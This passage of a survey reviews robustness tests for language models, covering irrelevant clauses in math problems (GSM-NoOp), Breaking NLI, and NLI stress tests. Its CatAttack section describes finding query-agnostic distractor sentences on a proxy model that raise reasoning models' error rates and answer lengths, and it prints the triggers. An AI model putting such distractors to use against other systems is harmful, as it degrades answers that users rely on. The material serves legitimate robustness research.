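Extra length doesn't explain the result for the strongest models, since GPT-4o scored 88.0% and o1-preview scored 94.0% on problems with two more clauses that do affect the calculation. Chance doesn't explain it either. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) found a statistically significant change in the scores of only 8 of 20 open models when just the names and numbers were different, but those changes are much smaller and the analysis leaves out GSM-NoOp.

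Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried to help the models with solved examples. In one experiment, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause, so the model only had to repeat the steps with new numbers. This improved some weaker models a lot but did not restore the accuracy of the stronger models that the paper plotted. In another experiment, the prompt contained eight solved GSM-NoOp problems, each with a clause that the solution ignores. Llama3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

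### The dispute over relevance

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match a problem to solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally. Training problems seldom contain unnecessary facts, so a model learns to convert every statement into an operation. For instance, it may treat a mention of a discount as a multiplication, whatever the context.

Critics argue that because school problems seldom contain unnecessary facts, a solver has good reason to think that a stated fact is there for a purpose. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the answer key is right. Jia and Liang raised the same question of validity for any altered text.

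The published examples differ in how defensible the models' wrong answers are. In one, a buyer pays for 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The correct answer in the key is $90 − $30 = $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini counted only the items kept and answered $63 − $24 = $39. Their reading is at least understandable, because the donation is a condition attached to the question. Another problem gives today's prices, asks what Liam should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291, which is hard to defend on any reading. The kiwi answer is also hard to defend, because small kiwis still count toward the total.

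*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, tested the critics' view. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading model from Anthropic, to write a new clause for each of 1,000 questions. Dropping malformed items left 945. GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, judged only 117 of the clauses to be irrelevant. One accepted clause offers a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller number. One rejected clause reports that three of a player's baskets were later counted as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which would change his total and make the answer key wrong.

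On the unfiltered problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed roughly the drop that Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. On the 117 accepted problems, the drop was between 0 and 2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero for any model. That many problems is enough to detect a drop of 30 points, but a drop of three or four could easily go unnoticed.

The post's data suggest that the drop depended on the choice of clauses rather than the age of the model. GPT-4o was in the original study, and its drop also disappeared after the filtering, while the two newer models still had the large drop before the filtering. The post instead presents the result as a sign that the 2024 findings no longer describe leading models.

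It is less certain that the filter removed only unfair items. It also rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which most people would probably ignore if the question concerned today's price. Language models decided which clauses were ambiguous, and they may have rejected the clauses that mislead language models. GPT-5.5 accepted 12% of the clauses, while Claude Opus 4.6, used as a second judge, accepted 36%. Their agreement was weak (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either judge's selection, but that would happen whether the rejected clauses were really ambiguous or both judges wrongly rejected the misleading ones.

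Another test of the critics' view is to warn the model that some facts may be irrelevant. If it uses an irrelevant fact only because it interprets every fact as relevant, the warning should correct the error. In GSM-IC the warning helped, but with the chain-of-thought prompt it recovered only 5.4 of the 22.6 points lost. The large gain from self-consistency also counts against a settled interpretation, because a model that consistently interpreted the extra fact as relevant would use it in most of its 20 answers. The eight solved GSM-NoOp problems serve as a warning too, and they didn't help Llama3-8B or Phi-3. However, all of these models are old or small, and a strong current model might respond better.

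Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems. But neither they nor Mirzadeh and colleagues report how people do on the altered problems. The critics would be right about the donation problem if many careful adults also answered $39, but wrong about the kiwi problem if nearly everyone answered 190.

### CatAttack: unrelated sentences and reasoning models

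The ambiguity largely disappears when the added sentence has nothing to do with the problem. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that can follow any problem and cause errors. They targeted reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long solution before answering. They called the method CatAttack, after one of its sentences, "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."

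Attacking a reasoning model directly is slow and expensive, so the researchers searched for attacks on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the developer of their main target, DeepSeek R1. They began with 2,000 problems and set aside 382 that DeepSeek V3 already got wrong. For each of the other 1,618, GPT-4o proposed text to put before or after the problem, and an automatic check tested whether the addition changed the problem's meaning. DeepSeek V3 then answered, and another model compared its answer with the correct one. The search ran for up to 20 rounds per problem and found successful attacks on 574 problems.

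Of those 574 altered problems, about 114 also led R1 to a wrong answer. Rajeev and colleagues read and solved these themselves. Although the problems had passed the automatic check, only 60% kept their original meaning, and R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of that group, leaving roughly 55 genuine failures. From these they chose three additions that don't depend on the problem: the cat sentence, advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", which is more a misleading hint than an irrelevant fact.

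One problem asks for the probability of at least 10 heads in 12 coin flips, given that the first two are heads. At least eight of the other ten must be heads, so the answer is (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 7/128. When an irrelevant sentence about cats was added to the problem, the model's answer changed to 7/32.

They then tested the three additions on 225 problems. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, R1's error rate rises from 1.5% to 4.5%, and that of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rises to 8.0%, or 2.83 times its usual rate. These combined rates count a problem as failed if any of the three additions produces a wrong answer, so the model has three chances to fail. If the usual rate is for a single attempt and errors are independent, three additions that had no effect would still give R1 a combined rate of 1 − 0.985³, or about 4.4%. The same calculation gives about 8.2%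 for the smaller model, so chance alone could account for both increases.

The separate figures are better evidence, and the increases they show are modest. R1's error rate was 1.7 times the usual one with the savings advice and twice the usual one with the hint, or about 3% of problems. If the paper numbers the additions consistently, the cat sentence didn't change R1's error rate, and the smaller model's rate was 1.24 times the usual one. Rajeev and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat* mentions increases of up to 700 percent for some models, but such ratios mean little without the starting rate.

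The effect on answer length looks larger. The table shows the percentage of answers to altered problems that were longer than the original answer by each factor.

| Model | More than 1.5 times | More than 2 times | More than 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| o1 | 26.4 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0 | 16.2 | 4.8 |
| Smaller model trained on R1's outputs | 42.2 | 32.5 | 15.3 |

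Longer answers cost more and take more time, even when they are correct. Some of the difference in length is probably ordinary variation, because a reasoning model's solutions to the same problem also differ in length between runs.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests still find substantial drops in accuracy, mostly with smaller models or in languages other than English. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added one to four irrelevant details to school problems in Bangla. Two were enough to lower the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%.

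*DAGGER* (2026), which also uses Bangla problems, compares ordinary models with reasoning models. With five solved examples in the prompt, the accuracy of the small Qwen 2.5 (3B) fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. The reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and wrote about five times as much text per problem. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for a person or thing other than the one in question, like the neighbors and relatives in GSM-IC. Written-out reasoning therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it, at least for models of this size in Bangla.

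*Lost in the Noise* (2026) measured attention inside a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on simple arithmetic problems with misleading text added. The model gave much more attention to the added words when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is consistent with the distractor entering the calculation, but a model that is already failing to solve the problem might also return to the added words more often.

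Training may help more than prompting. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems from graphs that record how quantities depend on each other. Such a graph lets a tester add a quantity that provably does not affect the answer, which avoids much of the argument over GSM-NoOp. Models still made more errors when these quantities were added, both in choosing the steps and in the arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors improved their results, including on kinds of problems outside the training data.

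*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* gives the best available figure for leading models on English school problems, a drop of 0 to 2 points, but this figure depends on the disputed filter. The leading models of 2026 appear to have no published scores on GSM-IC or with the CatAttack sentences. Nobody outside Apple can repeat the original GSM-NoOp test until the company releases the problems.

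## One changed word in sentence pairs: Glockner and colleagues, 2018

Glockner and colleagues tested whether NLI models can detect when changing a single word affects whether one sentence follows from another. They took photo captions from SNLI's training set as premises and made each hypothesis by copying the premise and replacing one word. From "A little girl is very sad", for example, they made "A little girl is very unhappy", which is an entailment. Most of their replacements create a contradiction instead, so a model that doesn't respond to the new word is overstable. The challenge set contains 8,193 pairs and is usually called Breaking NLI, after the title of their paper.

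### Building the pairs

The replacement words came from online resources for learners of English and fall into 14 categories, such as colors, drinks and countries. To create an entailment, Glockner and colleagues replaced a word with a synonym or a hypernym (a broader term, such as "animal" for "dog"). To create a contradiction, they used an antonym or a different member of the same class, such as "blue" for "red". They didn't aim for neutral pairs, but a few arose. For example, a couple drinking wine may or may not be drinking champagne.

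Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data and has a GloVe embedding, so no model could fail merely because a word was new to it. The number of training examples containing each word ranges from one for "Portugal" to about 248,000 for "man", with a median of about 150. Glockner and colleagues also discarded a sentence if the new word formed a bigram (a sequence of two words) that occurs fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. This removed odd combinations such as "Michael Syria", which results from replacing "Jordan" with "Syria" in a caption about Michael Jordan.

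Three crowdworkers then answered three yes/no questions about each pair:

1. Do the sentences describe the same event?
2. Does the hypothesis add new information to the premise?
3. Is the hypothesis incorrect or ungrammatical?

If even one worker answered yes to the third question, the pair was discarded. Otherwise, the majority answers determined the label. A no to the first question meant contradiction. If the event was the same, the label was neutral when there was new information and entailment when there was none.

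The first question matters most for a pair like "The man is holding a saxophone" and "The man is holding an electric guitar". A man can hold both, so the premise strictly neither proves nor rules out the hypothesis, and older textual entailment datasets would treat the pair as neutral. But under SNLI's same-event assumption, the premise mentions whatever is most prominent, so a caption for a man holding both instruments would presumably include the guitar. The second sentence must therefore describe a different event, which makes the pair a contradiction. This label is fair to models trained on SNLI, because they learned from hundreds of thousands of pairs labelled under the same assumption, but it would be less fair to a model that hadn't been told about the assumption.

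The assumption sometimes produces arbitrary labels. Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference*, point to a caption about a market woman surrounded by onions, eggs, tomatoes, beans "and many other things". The pair is labelled neutral when carrots replace the tomatoes, but contradiction when pumpkins do. Neutral seems the better label for both, since the other things could include either vegetable. Li and colleagues mention a number of such cases but don't count them.

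### Scores on the new pairs

Three of the five systems tested are neural models that use no dictionary. Decomposable Attention aligns similar words in the two sentences and compares the aligned words. ESIM also aligns words, but first runs a recurrent network over each sentence. The Residual-Stacked-Encoder encodes each sentence separately. The other two systems use WordNet, and one of them is also a neural model. All four neural models were trained on SNLI, and the table gives their accuracy in percent.

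| System | SNLI test | Breaking NLI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 51.9 | −32.8 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | −23.8 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | −22.3 |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet) | 88.6 | 83.5 | −5.1 |
| WordNet rule | not given | 85.8 | |
| People (estimate) | 87.7 | 94.1 | +6.4 |

ESIM matches the human estimate on the ordinary test but scores almost 30 points below the human estimate on the changed-word pairs, which people find easier. Two other models, which encode the two sentences separately, did about as badly. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann, 2018) reports 65.6% for InferSent and 65.1% for HBMP, the model it introduces.

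Whether more training data helped depended on the dataset. Adding MultiNLI nearly doubled the amount of data and raised ESIM's accuracy to 74.9% and Decomposable Attention's to 65.8%. Adding SciTail, a set of about 27,000 pairs from science exams, changed no model's accuracy by more than three points. SciTail is much smaller than MultiNLI and has no examples of contradiction, which is the correct label for most of the new pairs.

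### Which words the models confuse

Accuracy varied enormously between categories. The table shows half of them, again in percent.

| Category | Pairs | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | Residual-Stacked-Encoder | KIM | WordNet rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors (red, blue) | 699 | 85.0 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Cardinals (five, seven) | 759 | 53.5 | 75.5 | 53.1 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
| Nationalities (Greek, Italian) | 755 | 37.5 | 35.9 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 78.5 |
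| Countries (Mexico, Peru) | 613 | 15.2 | 25.4 | 66.2 | 70.8 | 100.0 |
| Ordinals (fifth, 16th) | 663 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 5.4 | 56.6 | 40.7 |
| Planets (Mars, Venus) | 60 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| Synonyms (happy, joyful) | 894 | 97.5 | 99.7 | 86.1 | 92.1 | 70.5 |

Photo captions often mention colors and rarely mention planets, so the models had far more chances to learn that red excludes blue than that Mars excludes Venus. However, the planet scores are unreliable, because ESIM's 3.3% is only 2 pairs out of 60, and InferSent got 75.0% in Talman and colleagues' test. The result for ordinals is more reliable, because there are 663 pairs and InferSent and HBMP also failed on them, scoring 7.4% and 4.5%.

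The models scored high on synonyms, but Glockner and colleagues suspect that they predicted entailment because the two sentences share almost all their words, not because they recognized the synonym. Li and colleagues retrained ESIM on SNLI, and their results support this explanation. Their figures imply that ESIM misclassified about 3,800 of the 7,164 contradictions and labeled about 3,300 of those 3,800 as entailment.

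Word embeddings explain part of the pattern. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Decomposable Attention is the best model for testing its effect, since it keeps the GloVe embeddings fixed during training. On contradictions, its accuracy fell steadily as the two swapped words became more similar:

| Cosine similarity of the two words | Contradictions right (%) |
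|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 46.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 42.3 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 37.5 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 29.7 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 20.2 |

This fits the low scores on ordinals and countries, which occur in much the same contexts. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was below 50% even for the least similar words. Color words presumably have similar embeddings too, yet the model got 85.0% of those pairs right.

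The other part of the explanation is how often the model saw the two words together in training. ESIM adjusts its embeddings as it trains, so it can learn from a contradiction that has one word in the premise and the other in the hypothesis. Glockner and colleagues counted such training examples for each pair of swapped words:

| Training contradictions with the same two words | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
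|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM's accuracy (%) | 40.2 | 70.6 | 91.4 | 92.1 | 97.5 | 98.5 |

ESIM can clearly learn that two words exclude each other, often from a handful of examples, but it seems not to generalize from particular pairs to the whole class of words. A person who understands ordinals knows that any two of them exclude each other. If a model needs about five examples for each pair, counting each order of the two words separately, it would need 20 × 19 × 5 = 1,900 examples to learn 20 ordinals. Glockner and colleagues call this a very inefficient way to learn simple facts about words.

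Neither table proves a cause. Words with similar embeddings may also rarely appear together in training contradictions, and the analysis does not separate these two factors. The frequency result is stronger because it has a plausible mechanism and a much larger effect.

### What a dictionary adds

The WordNet rule looks up only the two words that differ. It predicts entailment if they are synonyms or the new word is broader, neutral if the new word is narrower, and contradiction if they are antonyms or share a broader term within two steps. If WordNet lists no such relation, the rule gives no valid label and the answer counts as wrong. The rule scored 85.8% overall, partly helped by the test's design, since 706 of the pairs use antonyms taken from WordNet.

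KIM gives the same kind of information to a neural network. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge*, built it by adding five numbers to ESIM for each pair of words. Three are 1 or 0 and show whether the words are synonyms, antonyms or co-hyponyms (different words with the same hypernym, like "dog" and "wolf"). The other two show whether the first word is narrower or broader than the second, using the value 1 − n/8, where n is the number of steps between the words in WordNet's hierarchy. "Dog" is one step below "canid", which gives 0.875, and two below "carnivore", which gives 0.75.

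KIM uses these numbers in three places. It raises the attention between two words by a fixed amount if WordNet lists any relation between them, which makes it more likely to align "wheat" with "corn". It then includes the five numbers when it compares the aligned words. Finally, it gives related words more weight when it combines the comparisons into an overall prediction. When KIM was trained on all of SNLI, only the second use brought a significant gain.

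KIM beat ESIM by 17.9 points on Breaking NLI but by less than one point on the SNLI test. The large gain on Breaking NLI shows that ESIM lacked some of the knowledge in WordNet, so the small gain on SNLI means that its test seldom requires that knowledge. Chen and colleagues found a bigger benefit on SNLI when training data was scarce. With about 4,000 training pairs, the WordNet numbers raised accuracy from 62.4% to 72.6%.

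A model can fail to use a relation that WordNet contains. Li and colleagues describe a caption in which "South Korean" became "North Korean". WordNet relates "north" and "south", but KIM's attention did not focus on them enough and it answered wrongly. KIM had a different problem with the planets, where it got only three of the 60 pairs right and the rule got all of them. This may be because KIM's co-hyponym feature requires a shared hypernym, while the rule accepts a more distant one.

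### A set made mostly of contradictions

Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. A program that always answers "contradiction" would score 87.4%, better than every system that Glockner and colleagues tested, including the two that use WordNet. They acknowledge the bias in a footnote, where they warn against using the set for training or as the main test of an NLI system. They recommend it as a supplement to the original test.

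This imbalance does not explain the low scores. The models were trained on SNLI, where the three labels are nearly equally common, so their training did not favor contradiction. They scored far below what they would have gotten by always answering contradiction, which is evidence of a strong bias toward entailment. High scores are harder to interpret, because a model could get one just by tending to label near-identical sentences as contradictions. Measuring accuracy separately on the two main labels solves this problem. The next table does this with the results of Li and colleagues, who trained all four models on SNLI, and adds a simple average of the two accuracies.

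| System | Entailments right (%) | Contradictions right (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "contradiction" | 0 | 100 | 50.0 |
| ESIM | 99.4 | 46.6 | 73.0 |
| GPT | 84.9 | 72.6 | 78.8 |
| KIM | 97.3 | 79.0 | 88.2 |
| BERT | 98.0 | 93.0 | 95.5 |

By this measure every model beats the constant answer, and the ranking is more believable. The table also shows how much the scores depend on the training run. Li and colleagues' ESIM works out at about 53% overall, while Glockner and colleagues reported 65.6% for the same design.

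The imbalance probably also explains why the annotators had a lower Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, than SNLI's (0.61 against 0.67), although the pairs are easier. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when nearly nine pairs in ten have the same label.

Averaging can't make up for what the set lacks. It has only 47 neutral pairs, so it provides almost no evidence of whether a model can recognize when a premise neither entails nor contradicts a hypothesis. It also barely tests the direction of entailment. Li and colleagues checked the 982 entailments by hand and found that in all but 32 the two sentences are paraphrases, so each entails the other. They then swapped premise and hypothesis in those 32 pairs. A model that handles hypernyms correctly should stop predicting entailment after the swap, since a dog is an animal but an animal need not be a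 dog. The share of entailment predictions fell by 97 points for BERT, 78 for KIM and 25 for ESIM. These differences are large, but 32 pairs provide weak evidence for ranking models.

### Pretrained models

Pretrained models largely solved the test within a year. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* reports 92.2% for BERT-base and 94.2% for BERT-large, which is about the same as the human estimate of 94.1%. Two versions of MT-DNN, which is BERT trained further on several language tasks, scored nearly the same. All these models were fine-tuned on MultiNLI, so unlike ESIM they had not seen the captions in training. The small difference between BERT-base and BERT-large suggests that this kind of word knowledge doesn't require an especially large network.

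How a model is pretrained or fine-tuned seems to matter. GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, had also learned from a large amount of unlabelled text, yet it got only about 74% of the pairs right in Li and colleagues' test. Its errors differ from ESIM's. Its precision and recall imply that it labelled about 1,800 pairs neutral, although only 47 are. Without SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same event, a reader would also call the saxophone pair neutral, so some of GPT's errors may reflect a failure to adopt that assumption rather than gaps in what it had learned about the words.

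Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, found the same jump on a larger set that merges Breaking NLI with an antonym test by Naik and colleagues. Among models trained on MultiNLI, ESIM scored 63.2%, BERT-large 87.9%, RoBERTa-large 92.4% and XLNet-large 93.4%. These figures aren't comparable with the ones above because of the added antonym pairs. Liu and colleagues also trained BERT-base to rely less on the number of words the two sentences share, which raised its score from 85.6% to as much as 87.8%. The gain is small, perhaps because little of the earlier bias toward entailment remained.

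Some researchers doubt that BERT's NLI scores reflect an understanding of meaning. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes an experiment in which BERT was fine-tuned on corrupted, meaningless sentences and still scored unreasonably high on meaningful pairs. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) reports that models that succeed on one NLI dataset fail on another, although BERT compared favorably with the others. Both results are compatible with BERT's success on Breaking NLI. The hypotheses there are near-copies of captions, which removes most of the cues that let a model guess SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone. BERT must be using the relation between the original word and its replacement, but it may still rely on surface cues in datasets that contain them.

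Breaking NLI also uses words whose relation is mostly the same in any sentence. Verbs are often harder because their meaning can depend on the sentence. "Bezos runs Amazon" implies that he leads it, but "My mac runs macOS" implies that the computer executes it. Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Language Models for Lexical Inference in Context*, tested RoBERTa-large on 12,921 pairs that differ only in a verb or verbal phrase. An ordinary NLI classifier scored 73.6 F1, and one that inserted the two sentences into handwritten patterns such as "… because …" scored 76.7. They fine-tuned on only about 4,400 examples, so lack of training may account for some of the gap.

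Published results on Breaking NLI appear to stop with the pretrained models of about 2020. A fair test of a current large language model would have to state the same-event assumption in the prompt, and even then the pairs may be in its training data, as with Jia and Liang's sentences. The closest recent evidence is *MERGE*, in which Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) replaced a word shared by the premise and the hypothesis with the same new word in both, so that the label stays the same. For instance, "A girl is reading a book" and "A girl is reading" could become sentences about a woman. They tested models fine-tuned for NLI and two prompted ones, Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B, on at least 20 such variants of each problem.

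The models were about as accurate on single variants as on the original problems. Accuracy dropped significantly when a problem counted as solved only if the model got a large share of its variants right, and Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that the models generalize poorly. But a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 20 variants of a problem right only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The result is therefore better evidence of inconsistency than of missing word knowledge. It covers two small models from 2024.

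## Stress tests by type of error: Naik and colleagues, 2018

Glockner and colleagues decided in advance which weakness to test, but for *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues started from a good model's mistakes. They sorted a sample of its errors on MultiNLI by likely cause, then wrote programs that generate thousands of new sentence pairs with the same difficulties. Because each of their six tests targets one kind of error, a developer should also be able to tell from a low score what went wrong, though the causes proved harder to separate in practice.

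### From mistakes to tests

The model, by Nie and Bansal, was the best sentence encoder (a model that encodes the two sentences separately) on MultiNLI, and was closely related to the Residual-Stacked-Encoder that Glockner and colleagues tested. Naik and colleagues read 100 of its mistakes and sorted them as follows.

| Apparent cause | Share of errors (%) | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 29 | Word overlap |
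| Negation | 13 | Negation |
| Real-world knowledge | 12 | None |
| Ambiguity | 6 | None |
| Antonyms | 5 | Antonyms |
| Numerical reasoning | 4 | Numbers |
| Premise much longer than hypothesis | 3 | Length mismatch |
| Faulty grammar or spelling | 3 | Spelling |
| No obvious cause | 26 | None |

The word overlap category combines two opposite errors. When the sentences shared many words, the model tended to predict entailment even if the hypothesis didn't follow. When they shared very few, it tended to predict neutral even if the hypothesis did follow. In the negation errors, a word such as "no" or "not" led the model to predict contradiction. For example, it predicted that "Enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway production of The Lion King dwindles" contradicted the hypothesis that the show "is no longer enthusiastically attended".

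The six tests cover a little over half of the errors. Naik and colleagues left out real-world knowledge because a program can't easily generate sentence pairs that test it, and ambiguity because people disagree on the answers. The share of errors assigned to each type is approximate, since it depends on a reader's judgement of why a model failed. For instance, one of the word overlap examples has "not" in both sentences and could plausibly have been classified as negation.

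### How the programs build the pairs

For the antonym test, a program identified the sense of each noun and adjective in every premise and hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set, which is held out from training. It then replaced one of these words in the sentence with an antonym from WordNet. The original sentence became the premise and the altered one the hypothesis, with contradiction as the correct label. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) gives the example of the premise "The Joint Venture had justified itself by failure", with a hypothesis that ends in "success" instead. The program made 1,561 pairs from the matched part of the development set, whose genres also occur in the training data. All the scores below are for matched genres, except those on the number test, which has only one version.

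MultiNLI has few pairs about quantities, so the premises for the number test come from a collection of algebra problems. Naik and colleagues discarded the complicated problems and selected about 2,500 sentences that contain a number and name a person, place or organization. One is "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags". Simple rules then produce a pair for each label:

- Entailment: change a number and put "less than" or "more than" before it so that the statement stays true. Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement.
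- Contradiction: either change a number, or put "less than" or "more than" before an unchanged one. Tim has more than 350 pounds of cement.
- Neutral: swap the two sentences of the entailment pair. If Tim has less than 750 pounds, he may or may not have 350.

This gives 7,596 pairs.

Three tests add a tautology, a statement that is always true, to ordinary MultiNLI pairs. In one pair, the premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" and the hypothesis is "The country's history has been turbulent". The word overlap test appends "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and the negation test appends "and false is not true" to it. The length mismatch test appends "and true is true" five times to the premise instead.

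None of these additions changes the correct label. Call the premise p, the hypothesis h and the tautology T. The premise entails the hypothesis if h is true in every situation where p is true, contradicts it if h is false in all of those situations, and is neutral towards it if h is true in some and false in others. The label therefore depends only on the situations in which each sentence is true. Since T is always true, "p and T" is true in the same situations as p, and "h and T" in the same situations as h. Adding T with "or" instead could change the label, because "h or T" is true in every situation, so every premise would entail it.

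Jia and Liang's distractors would not have worked for this task, because a hypothesis with a new factual claim attached may no longer follow from the premise. The tautologies also don't depend on the item or the model, so every model gets the same test.

The spelling test changes one word in the hypothesis by swapping two adjacent letters, as in "teh" for "the", or by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. The idea came from research on how such noise affects machine translation.

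Three annotators checked samples of the generated pairs. At least two of them agreed with the program's label for 86% of the antonym pairs and 91% of the number pairs, and they considered 98% of the number pairs trivial for a person. Agreement with the correct label was 91% on the word overlap test and 85% on length mismatch. Naik and colleagues give no separate figure for negation. The antonym figure matters most for interpreting the scores, because it suggests about one label in seven is doubtful. Replacing a word with its antonym doesn't always produce a contradiction, for example when the word is part of a metaphor or the program misjudged its sense.

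### Six models on six tests

Naik and colleagues tested four published sentence encoders and two simple baselines. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| System | Original pairs | Antonyms | Numbers | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal's encoder | 74.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
| Character-aware encoder | 73.7 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
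| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| BiLSTM (baseline) | 70.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| CBOW (baseline) | 63.5 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 |

Every model lost accuracy on every test. The encoder with the best score on ordinary items did worst on four of the six stress tests, while the BiLSTM, a plain recurrent network, came second on word overlap and negation. As with AddSent, a model's rank on ordinary items poorly predicted its rank on the stress tests.

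Nie and Bansal's encoder lost 23 points when a single word was misspelled, while the character-aware encoder lost about five. Nie and Bansal's encoder has one embedding for each whole word, so it has no useful embedding for "teh". The character-aware encoder also builds embeddings from letters, and a misspelled word keeps most of its letters. RiverCorners and the BiLSTM also lost only about five points, even though they rely on word embeddings. Both average over all the words of a sentence, which limits the influence of any one of them. CBOW, which adds up the word embeddings, lost the least.

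The spelling scores in the table are for swapped letters in nouns and adjectives. Nie and Bansal's encoder did about as badly (49.7%) when the typo was in a function word, such as an article or a pronoun. A sentence loses almost no information without the word "the", so the low score must come mainly from having an unknown word in the sentence.

### Why some scores are below chance

Random guessing would get about 33% on any of these tests, yet five of the six models scored under 16% on antonyms, so their errors must be systematic. On average, 86.4% of the four published encoders' mistakes on this test were predictions of entailment. For the character-aware encoder the figure was 99.8%, so it labelled about 88% of the pairs entailment, although the correct label was always contradiction. The two sentences in a pair differ by only one word, and the models evidently treated that similarity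 as a sign of entailment. Breaking NLI exposed the same bias in models trained on SNLI.

Ordinary test items hide this weakness. The baseline models averaged 67% on the MultiNLI pairs that annotators had marked as involving antonyms. Naik and colleagues suspect that surface cues in MultiNLI helped. Ordinary pairs also usually differ in more than one word, so the models were less likely to predict entailment.

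Seeing two words as opposites in training helped but wasn't enough. Naik and colleagues compared RiverCorners, the best model on antonyms, with the character-aware encoder. Both were right on 171 pairs and both were wrong on 982. Of the antonym pairs both got right, 89.8% had occurred in contradictions in the training data, but so had 57.2% of those both got wrong. This partly agrees with Glockner and colleagues' finding that ESIM was nearly always right on word pairs it had seen often in contradictions. Frequency may explain some of the difference here too, because the antonyms the character-aware encoder got right were nearly twice as common in training as those only RiverCorners got right.

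On the number test, a model that always answered entailment would get a third of the pairs right. Nie and Bansal's encoder got only 21.2%, so it must also have got many of the entailment pairs wrong. Naik and colleagues looked at 4,337 errors shared by this encoder and the BiLSTM. In 78% of them, the models predicted entailment for a neutral or contradictory pair, again because the sentences share nearly all their words. Most of the rest were true entailments containing "more than" or "less than", which the models labelled contradiction. Crowdworkers had often used these phrases when writing contradictions for MultiNLI. The models therefore seem to have followed word overlap and these phrases, two surface cues that sometimes conflict, without comparing the numbers.

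### What the negation test measures

The word overlap test, despite its name, reduces overlap. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis is "Two dogs are running", all four words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. With "and true is true" added to the hypothesis, only four of eight do. A model that treats shared words as evidence of entailment should therefore shift toward neutral, and this is mostly what happened. False neutral answers rose from 38.5% to 83.2% of the BiLSTM's errors, and from 32.9% to 84.7% of the character-aware encoder's. For Nie and Bansal's encoder, the share rose only from 33.2% to 43.2%. False neutral answers made up about half of its extra errors, so lower overlap can't fully explain its result.

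The negation test added "and false is not true", which should produce many false contradictions if "not" makes a model predict contradiction. Naik and colleagues found no increase in false contradictions. They found more false neutral answers, as on the word overlap test, and concluded that adding unrelated words had a stronger effect than adding negation.

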